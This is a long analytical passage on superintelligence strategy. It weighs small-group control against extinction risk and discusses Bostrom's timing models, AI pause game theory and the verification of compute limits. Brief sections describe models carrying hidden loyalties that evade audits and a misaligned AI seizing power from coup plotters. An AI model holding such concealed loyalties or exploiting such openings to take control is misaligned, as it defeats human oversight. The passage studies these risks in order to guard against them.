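| Value of small-group control | Equally bad risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 (nearly as good as shared power) | 2% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
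| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 23% |
| −1 (worse than extinction) | 46% |

Which row is right depends heavily on how bad the worst rulers would be. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of generous rulers and a future worth 0.8, a 30 per cent chance of selfish rulers and a future worth 0.4, and a 10 per cent chance of cruel rulers and a future worth −1. The average is 0.5. If the future under cruel rulers is worth −6 instead, the average falls to zero, and small-group control is as bad as extinction even though nine groups in ten would rule tolerably. Somebody who thinks great suffering is far worse than death will therefore fear a monopoly much more than somebody who mainly wants humanity to survive.

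With the average of 0.5, abuse is half as bad as extinction, so the 32 per cent risk from a sole holder counts as 16 per cent. That is below the 18 per cent threshold, so the monopoly would narrowly beat even the well-used delay. The margin is too small to base a decision on, but it shows that a judgement about rulers' values can reverse the choice.

Preventing coups would also remove one path to loss of control. People who used AI to stage a coup would have to trust it with enormous power, and they could not easily ask other humans to check the AI, because those humans might expose the plot. If the AI was misaligned, it would have an excellent opportunity to take over from the people who thought they were using it. Torges's estimate leaves out this danger because it assumes that alignment is solved.

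### Safeguards on a sole holder

Hadshar thinks almost everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, since they might lose out to a rival. The main difficulty is that people in authority could remove a safeguard once it became inconvenient. Safeguards are therefore easiest to establish before anyone knows who will hold the monopoly, and they last longer if the holder can't remove them alone.

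Auditors can search for hidden loyalties by checking who changed the training data, or by testing whether a model favours a particular person when it seems safe to do so. To measure the auditors' skill, the developer can plant a loyalty in a test model and see whether they find it. If they start to miss planted loyalties, or lose access to training records, the safeguard is failing. Even if they caught four hidden loyalties in five, the fifth model would pass and might then help to train and audit its successors. Audits also do nothing about open loyalty, such as when a model's builders publicly design it to obey the President.

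Shared access would give other institutions some of the holder's abilities. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar favoured giving several branches of government the best AI systems. A legislature could then use them to check what the executive told it, and a court could use them to examine evidence that no human could follow. The clearest warning sign would be a growing gap between the systems the holder used and those it shared. But if other institutions relied on the holder's data centres, the holder could cut off their access when they needed it most, and giving them their own copies of the weights would create more chances for theft. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Under a monopoly, a government could do this only by accepting weaker systems from the other suppliers.

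Laws could limit government use of AI by forbidding the army to train systems that obey one person, requiring its AI systems to refuse illegal orders, and making agencies keep records that a court can inspect. These laws would help most against a general or an official who had no power to change them. They would help less against an executive coup, because a leader who controls the legislature can rewrite the law first, and one who controls the courts can have almost any order declared legal. Early signs of trouble would be emergency exemptions that never expire, or versions of a model that lack the rule to refuse illegal orders.

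A separate oversight body can watch the holder's leaders and, in some cases, replace them. Its weakness is that other people choose its members and can change its powers. Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, made on 26 October 2026, shows one way to divide such powers. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. Amodei and six other people own one special share through a company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reports that this share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so public shareholders cannot outvote its owners.

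*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the founders' majority covers general shareholder matters, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the board. The trustees could therefore resist the founders through their choice of directors. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

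This structure protects the company well against investors who want faster profits at the expense of safety. It protects less well against the founders, because the trust can't restrain them if the employees take their side. Seven people also count as a small group by Torges's definition, although a majority of the votes in one company is very far from control of the future. Rival companies and a government that can still overrule Anthropic do more to prevent such control than anything in the filing, but a merger of the leading companies would remove the rivals.

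The government has not yet used much of its power to monitor AI companies. At the White House on 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest ones signed "morally binding" commitments. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitments leave audits to the companies' own boards and that no public authority will receive the reports or impose sanctions. If auditors working for a future monopolist found a hidden loyalty to its chief executive, they would report it to the company's board, and the government might never learn of it.

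## How long a delay is worth its cost

If a delay applied to everyone, there would be no sole holder to restrain, but people would keep dying while waiting for medicine that superintelligence might have provided. To see how long a delay could be justified despite those deaths, we assume for now that governments could start and end one at will. Whether rivals would comply is a separate problem.

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it adds in other risks. Suppose that launching superintelligence today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a year of safety research would cut this to 18 per cent. Waiting would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points. If 1 per cent of people die of other causes during the year, they lose an 80 per cent chance of benefiting, which averages to a loss of 0.8 points across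 everyone, so the wait is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile when research slows down or little risk is left to remove.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this reasoning to people alive today. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal illness than like Russian roulette, as others had described it, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

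The simplest version has only two options, launching at once or never. Without superintelligence, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, medicine might give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everybody with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, or x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, this threshold would fall to 33 per cent.

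Bostrom then allows for waiting, and assumes that safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r measures the speed of safety progress. If research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(1 − g). When g is 10 per cent, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6 per cent. A risk that starts at 20 per cent falls to the threshold in eight months, and one that starts at 50 per cent takes 9.4 years.

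| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

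Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. If a 50 per cent risk falls by a hundredth each year, the first year of waiting removes half a point of risk, while the deaths during that year are equivalent to about 1.25 points, so there is no reason to wait. If the risk falls by nine-tenths each year, almost none is left after two years. Long waits make sense between these extremes, when research is slow enough to need many years but fast enough to justify them.

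However, the death rate in this calculation is too high for the early years. A constant rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average lifespan, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people now die each year, or 0.75 per cent. With that figure in Bostrom's formula, the threshold for 10 per cent progress drops from 18.6 to 6 per cent. The best wait rises from eight months to about 11 years for a starting risk of 20 per cent, and from 9 years to 20 for a starting risk of 50 per cent. The true waits are somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even so, the very short waits in the table depend a good deal on the assumption of a constant 2.5 per cent death rate.

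### Impatience, better lives and age

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, so Bostrom discounts each future year by 3 per cent. A life of 1,400 years is then worth only about 1.8 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times as much, so there is less reason to take risks for it. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the gain grows again and the best wait gets shorter. Finally, Bostrom adjusts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. The next table shows the best waits when safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk a year.

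| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future discounted at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Discounted, and life after launch twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Discounted, twice as good, and risk-averse | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Assuming an even better life after launch has a limited effect, because it also makes surviving to enjoy that life more important. With the same discounting and progress, a risk above about 34 per cent is worth reducing before launch however good that life might be.

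The averages also hide a conflict between generations. Under the basic formula, if the risk is falling by 10 per cent a year, an 80-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying each year should accept a launch once the risk is down to about 48 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that superintelligence is supposed to provide, so loses almost nothing by waiting a year. Bostrom argues that policies which give priority to the worst off should favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Grandparents and grandchildren may each want a date that better suits the other, but Bostrom guesses that these effects roughly cancel out.

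Medical advances made without superintelligence would change the answer more. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them would still be alive. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. This is a good objection, because the main tables in effect assume there will be none. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile, but points out that it has been slow so far.

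### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to progress at a moderate pace until AGI exists, then speed up sharply because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow again later as they run out of easier problems.

In one of the paper's scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once developers have the system, risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 per cent a year for the five years after that, and 2 per cent a year from then on. The first two of these stages last 1.3 years and remove almost half the risk. If launching today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best choice is to pause for those 1.3 years before launching. The best pause is about nine months if the risk is 20 per cent, and five years if it is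 95 per cent.

If developers could also get the system immediately instead of in five years, the best plan with a starting risk of 20 or 50 per cent would be to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then stop briefly before putting it into full use.

The advice depends on what causes the burst of safety progress. If researchers need the finished system, hurrying towards it gives them an earlier start. If they could learn most of the same things from the weaker systems they already have, a pause now could be useful. The plan also leaves developers with a very dangerous system just when they have the most reason to use it. Pausing before launch does not make the launch safe either, since a risk that started at 50 per cent would still be about 26 per cent at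 the end of the pause.

A fixed date is also a poor guide when nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests, which more dangerous systems fail more often. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails. In the five-year scenario, with the starting risk unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from about 20 to 17 per cent. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

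### Whose interests count

The most common objection to Bostrom's models is that they count only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, and many people care about that. A fairly small amount of concern for those generations is enough to reverse the advice to hurry. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader reruns the basic model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent and progress that cuts it by 10 per cent a year, the recommended wait grows from eight months to 11 years. By then the risk would be about 6 per cent, and people could still expect to live for about 1,000 years.

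Another objection is based on a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then be rated the same as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Most people would be horrified by the first launch, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the second is worse, because survivors of the first could have children and rebuild.

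Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions, not that a 97 per cent risk is "acceptable". He noted that the model ignores how the gains and losses fall on different people, and that there may be a moral difference between deliberately killing a random group and allowing technology to progress. In a separate exchange, he wrote that he would not endorse the focus on existing people as his view all things considered, but that it was worth working out because it could be part of a more plausible view. The paper concludes that its analysis does not support any particular policy without further argument.

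That is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it also means nobody should quote the 97 per cent as a level of risk a government could accept.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this kind of defence inadequate because policymakers may follow the advice without the qualifications. He also thinks the models misdescribe what living people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than name a figure like 20 or even 1 per cent. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A vote would let the people who bear the risk decide whether they want the benefit, though it would not determine the best date.

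### The survival of civilisation

The same reasoning can apply to humanity as a whole. Civilisation faces some yearly risk from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats, and a safe superintelligence might greatly reduce that risk. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* points out that a delay could therefore raise total risk if the dangers from other technologies are large compared with those from AI.

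Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent over a century, and a yearly death rate of 0.75 per cent for individuals. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, a delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by only 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy for at least several years, though maybe not for decades. He thinks an ideally coordinated world would spend several years developing superintelligence, and possibly much longer.

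Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) gives an exact rule for this version of the choice. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the yearly background risk. Bostrom calls the model minimalist, and its key assumption is that a successful launch permanently ends the background risk. If b is the yearly background risk and safety research removes a fixed proportion r of the remaining AI risk each year, humanity should launch when the AI risk has fallen to b / (b + r).

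With Carlsmith's background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, that threshold is about 0.9 per cent, and a risk that started at 20 per cent would take 29 years to reach it. With a background risk of 1 per cent a year, the wait would be about eight years. Calculations for civilisation as a whole can justify a much longer delay than Bostrom's, mainly because far fewer things threaten everyone at once than threaten each person.

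There are two reasons not to take the 29 years literally. Safety research might not keep up the same pace for three decades, and the background risk could rise during the delay if, for example, weaker AI helps more people make biological weapons. But people could also use weaker AI to reduce the background risk, and the first years after a safe launch might still be dangerous. Carlsmith thinks the early gains from safety research would probably outweigh even a higher background risk.

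He also warns advocates of delay against insisting on something like a formal proof of safety. On the numbers above, once the AI risk is down to 0.9 per cent, reducing it to 0.1 per cent would take another 21 years at the same pace. Humanity would face about two percentage points of background risk to remove 0.8 points of AI risk.

### Growth and slow adoption

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He values a year of life at about six times what a person consumes in a year. At first, another year of AI is worth the risk, because it adds 10 per cent to consumption and the risk of death is as bad as losing about 6 per cent of it.

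As people get richer, though, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same amount, the best plan is to use the AI for 40 years and then stop. By then people would consume about 55 times as much, and humanity would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls off faster, at a rate economists also consider realistic, the best plan is to stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

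Jones's model assumes that the yearly risk never falls, so it can show when to stop using a dangerous AI but not how long to wait for a safer one. Bostrom notes that if AI saves lives as well as making money, Jones's planner accepts a much higher total risk, because people are then accepting one risk of death to reduce another.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model the gradual adoption of a technology that raises productivity in every sector that uses it but may turn out to be harmful. Sectors that come to depend on it may be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger over time, so the best policy in their model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as harm comes to look less likely. If the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a more powerful technology should be adopted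 more slowly, even though each year of waiting gives up more output.

This result depends on learning about the danger before most of the economy is exposed to it. That may be realistic for fraud, accidents or the misuse of ordinary AI products, which supports releasing those products sector by sector. It is much less realistic for a system that could escape control in the laboratory, before any sector has adopted it.

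### Abrupt progress when a pause ends

A pause could also raise the risk of the eventual launch, although the discussion so far has assumed that pausing only lowers that risk. If a pause stops large training runs while companies keep building chips and improving their methods, developers will have a large stock of unused capacity when it ends, which researchers call an overhang. AI could then advance in one jump through stages that would otherwise have taken years.

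Suppose a pause lasts three years, methods become twice as efficient every eight months, and the supply of chips doubles every year. Methods would improve about 23-fold and chips would increase eightfold, so the first training run after the pause could effectively be about 180 times as large as the last run before it. The real figure might be much lower, since companies have less reason to buy chips they cannot use, and researchers improve their methods partly by training large models.

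A jump like this would be dangerous because nobody would have experience with the systems in between. Bostrom adds that society would miss the chance to adapt to weaker AI, and that in an extreme case a pause might last until people could build dangerous systems on home computers, when no government could control them.

An overhang can cancel the benefit of a pause. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, a three-year pause reduces a 20 per cent risk to 14.6 per cent. If the sudden restart then makes the launch 37 per cent more dangerous, the risk returns to 20 per cent.

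Governments could restrict chips and research on methods as well as training, but they would then have to control far more activity. They could also raise the training limit in steps. If the limit tripled every six months, clearing a 180-fold backlog would take more than two years, even if nobody made more chips or discovered better methods in the meantime. Ending a three-year pause safely might therefore take nearly as long as the pause itself, and governments should count that time as part of the delay.

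### A pause that becomes permanent

Some people oppose even a short pause because they fear it would never end. Bostrom compares the problem to that of a swimmer who has decided to go into cold water. At the edge, the shock is immediate and the pleasure of swimming comes later, so the swimmer keeps putting off getting in. Leaders might similarly agree that superintelligence should come one day but always find a reason why it should not come this year.

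This could happen even if every individual were consistent. The people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so a wait of a few decades may suit them. By the end of it, younger people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but he worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that can set the date as it likes. If a developer pauses only by using up its own lead, the pause ends when a rival catches up.

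*Bostrom Goes Unheard* puts the chance that humanity could prevent AGI indefinitely at between 1 and 10 per cent, assuming that AGI is not especially hard to build and that civilisation survives for at least a few decades. The figure is low partly because getting everyone to pause at all would be very difficult, so the chance would presumably be higher once a strict worldwide pause was in force.

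Suppose a pause would raise the chance of safely launching superintelligence from 80 to 90 per cent, and its only downside is that it might become permanent. If never building superintelligence is as bad as extinction, the pause is worthwhile as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 11 per cent. Few people would rate it that badly, since humanity could go on living much as it does now. If a future without superintelligence is half as good as one with a safe superintelligence, the pause is worthwhile as long as that chance is below 25 per cent.

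## Whether rivals would keep to a delay

A worthwhile delay can still fail, because one country may keep to it while another carries on. Critics of a pause on superintelligence often say this is bound to happen, since each country would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, however, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and a hare if the other won't. A pause would be much easier to keep if the countries were in a stag hunt, because neither would gain by breaking it alone.

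### When waiting is the best reply to waiting

In Carlsmith's example, two countries each think extinction is 50 per cent likely if they build superintelligence first, 60 per cent likely if their rival does, and 10 per cent likely if neither rushes. To turn these risks into payoffs, suppose each country values extinction at 0, a future it leads at 1, a future its rival leads at 0.5 and a shared future at 0.75. Suppose also that each has an even chance of finishing first if both rush. If both wait, the payoff for each is then 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.68, and the other payoffs can be calculated the same way.

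| Own choice | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. A country should wait if it thinks its rival is at least 46 per cent likely to wait, and rush otherwise. Carlsmith points out that such expectations can be self-fulfilling, because a country that announces that its rival will certainly cheat gives the rival a reason to cheat.

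Waiting is the best reply to waiting if 0.9 times the value of a shared future is more than 0.5. This condition can fail if the two countries are hostile enough. Suppose a country thinks its rival's rule would be as bad as extinction, and values a shared future at 0.5, halfway between its own rule and its rival's. Rushing then beats waiting by 0.50 to 0.45 even when the rival waits, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a shared future is always valued at that halfway point, rushing becomes the better reply to waiting when a country values its rival's rule at less than about a ninth of its own.

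A country's choice also depends on its estimate of the risk. In Carlsmith's example, waiting cuts a country's own risk to a fifth. If that ratio always held, a country with the original values would rush past a waiting rival unless it put its own risk of extinction above about 29 per cent. A government that saw no risk would get 0.75 from either a mutual pause or a mutual race, so it would have no reason even to sign an agreement. Carlsmith worries about this kind of player, who fits neither game.

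The incentives can also favour delay more strongly than in a stag hunt. If both countries finish, and either system could independently kill everyone, humanity has only a 20 per cent chance of surviving a mutual race (0.5 × 0.4). The race is then worth 0.15 to each country, less than the 0.20 it gets by waiting while its rival rushes, so each should wait whatever the other does.

### How bad a catastrophe has to look

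*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* works out when a pause is in a state's own interest. Two states each choose to race, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if they win, or to pause, which makes them slower but perfectly safe. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs both states C. Let L be a state's chance of losing if both make the same choice, and let σ measure how uncertain the technology is. A high σ means that a small lead in capability does little to settle who wins. Pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses if

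C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

For two evenly matched states, L is a half, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Cost at which a state pauses if its rival does | Cost at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
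| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. That gain is not worth a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the gap in value between defeat and catastrophe is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would probably agree that it is at least that large. If the ratio is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a stag hunt, which the paper calls the world of "Trust". Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does, and below 1.6, both race.

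A pause is less stable when one state is ahead of the other. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once the cost passes about 1.4, the leader will pause even if its rival races, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard won't pause until the cost reaches about 3.6, so between those values the leader pauses alone and the laggard tries to overtake it.

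The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would move them towards a pause. Its evidence is expert statements, safety summits and opinion polls. In one poll, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is fair evidence of public worry in the United States, but a stable pause depends just as much on how China's leaders see the risk. Two of the seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

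### Enmity and what rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which states can choose any level of safety from none to complete. More safety makes a shared disaster less likely but slows a state down. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. Decisiveness measures how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race.

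More enmity leads to less safety. The effect is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.45, it avoids disaster 90 per cent of the time if enmity is 0.5, but only 50 per cent of the time if enmity is 0.9. If enmity is 0.9 and the lead shrinks to 0.09, it avoids disaster 10 per cent of the time.

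Uncertainty about the research itself usually makes a race safer, because a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so might not help it win. This agrees with the moratorium game, where a higher σ lowers both thresholds. Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities has mixed effects, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart but cut corners to get ahead when they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open knowledge of capabilities is safer than secrecy on balance, except in very decisive races.

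They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four.

Inspectors who check a pause also show each side how close the other is to superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not model treaties, but their result suggests that this knowledge should calm the rivals while superintelligence is distant and uncertain. If both think it is a few months of predictable work away, the same knowledge could make them sprint for it, so it seems better to begin inspections early.

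A laggard may also need a reason to stay behind. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes enforce itself, because the leader can stop sharing if the laggard cheats.

### How long an agreement could last

None of these games includes a state that promises to pause and then secretly carries on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time the other side would have to discover the cheating and respond, and whether that is enough to deter it.

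In the model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes about 11 per cent of the gap in capability each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. At the start, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, because it relies increasingly on its own slower research. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only six months.

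Gan then supposes that both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but they keep installing chips, and compute doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later can therefore move faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. This catch-up time is the leader's response window, the time it has to detect the programme and restart its own.

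Monitoring has to be likely enough to catch cheating within that window that cheating isn't worthwhile. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1 from an open race. If a country cheats and its rival finds out in time, it ends up in the open race, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being found out in time is at least 32 per cent (0.7 divided by 2.2). With a 12-month window, monitoring would have to uncover a secret programme in about 31 months on average, falling to about 15 months by the end of the second year.

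Better monitoring costs more, and no country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from a pause rather than a race. At Gan's assumed cost, countries reach this limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has fallen to 6.9 months. The table shows how other assumptions change the date.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and each can check this | 25.5 |
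| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable, without making cheating more attractive. The example stops applying after month 31.8 because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and anyone who started cheating that late would not catch up before the leader was due to restart anyway.

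These inputs describe a scenario. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supplied the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, and Gan fitted the rate of diffusion to them. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The dates are very sensitive to these choices. In Gan's simulations, for example, an open race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, much higher than the risk assumed in the payoffs above. With the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart it would not deter cheating. After six months of safety research, the risk would be low enough to make the threat credible, and the pause could hold from then until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe can therefore lead a government to want a pause while making its threat to end the pause hard to believe.

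The model may overestimate what a country could gain by cheating. Even if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Cheating is worthwhile only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it to attack. But monitoring that is just good enough to deter a rational government would still miss 68 per cent of secret programmes until it was too late, so a government that misjudged the odds and cheated anyway would probably succeed.

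The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates. It follows from the growth of compute, and it suggests that an agreement should also limit new chips. It is also a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's own Plan A, which includes a five-year pause by the United States and China.

### Pacing rules that raise the risk

Gan also considers what happens if only the leader restrains itself. A government might cap the risk its developers run each month, or make them do their research with a model that is some months old. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones is a very short version of the second rule. If there were no follower, the cap would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent, and the older-model rule would lower it to 68 per cent. But with a follower racing behind, the risk to the world rises from 80 to 97 per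 cent under the cap, and to 87 per cent under the older-model rule.

Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when its systems are most dangerous. The follower, which does less safety research, then has time to catch up and take the same risks. An early 12-month pause by the leader works much better, cutting the world's risk to 29 per cent. However, all these figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. If the follower's project continues regardless, the 12-month pause leaves a 94 per cent risk, only slightly below the 99 per cent from a race.

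### Catching up with better algorithms

A limit on chips would not stop algorithmic progress. Carlsmith uses a rate at which the compute needed halves every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would match the leader's frozen system in about 27 months. If methods become g times more efficient each year, catching up takes ln 10 / ln g years, so a sixfold yearly gain would cut the time to about 15 months. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of the yearly gain ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

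| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rogue with 10% of the compute | Rogue with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

If the rogue could also double its stock of chips each year, the 15 months would fall to 11.

The same arithmetic applies to any limit on the size of a training run. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips now and efficiency rises sixfold a year, it will take about 46 chips in three years and one in just over five. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting smaller and smaller sites. Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

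### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest thing to track, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend following chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. New chips could also report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange signals with servers around the world. This would require fewer visits, but a country that extracted a chip's secret key could make the chip report a false location.

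Inspectors would then have to check what the chips were doing. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample on machines that both sides trusted. If the recorded jobs accounted for nearly all the available time, too little would be left for a large unrecorded training run. A data centre could also connect its chips in small groups, say of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The chips could still run a model to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.

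Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. They point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, so governments willing to admit inspectors and cameras could start with those. Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite their deep distrust of each other.

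Other activities are much harder to check:

- **Research on algorithms** needs no special building. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce a ban on it at home fairly well, but could hardly be sure that a rival state wasn't sponsoring it in secret. Interviews with researchers would help for now, because few people can advance the frontier and somebody would notice if they disappeared into a secret programme.
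- **Deleted models** may still exist. Developers make many copies of a model's weights during training, and the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. Even a country that had deleted every copy could not prove it.
- **Military sites and smuggled chips** may be out of inspectors' reach, either because a state refuses them access or because it doesn't know where the chips are.

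Ending a pause would also be difficult, because an international body would need to see how a new system worked to judge whether it was safe. Carlsmith expects each government to assume that the body's staff would leak what they learned to its rivals. Every approval might then help secret projects catch up. Carlsmith concludes that limits on compute could probably hold for a few years, but that a pause of several decades might be impossible because research is hard to check.

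### Why the window may be closing

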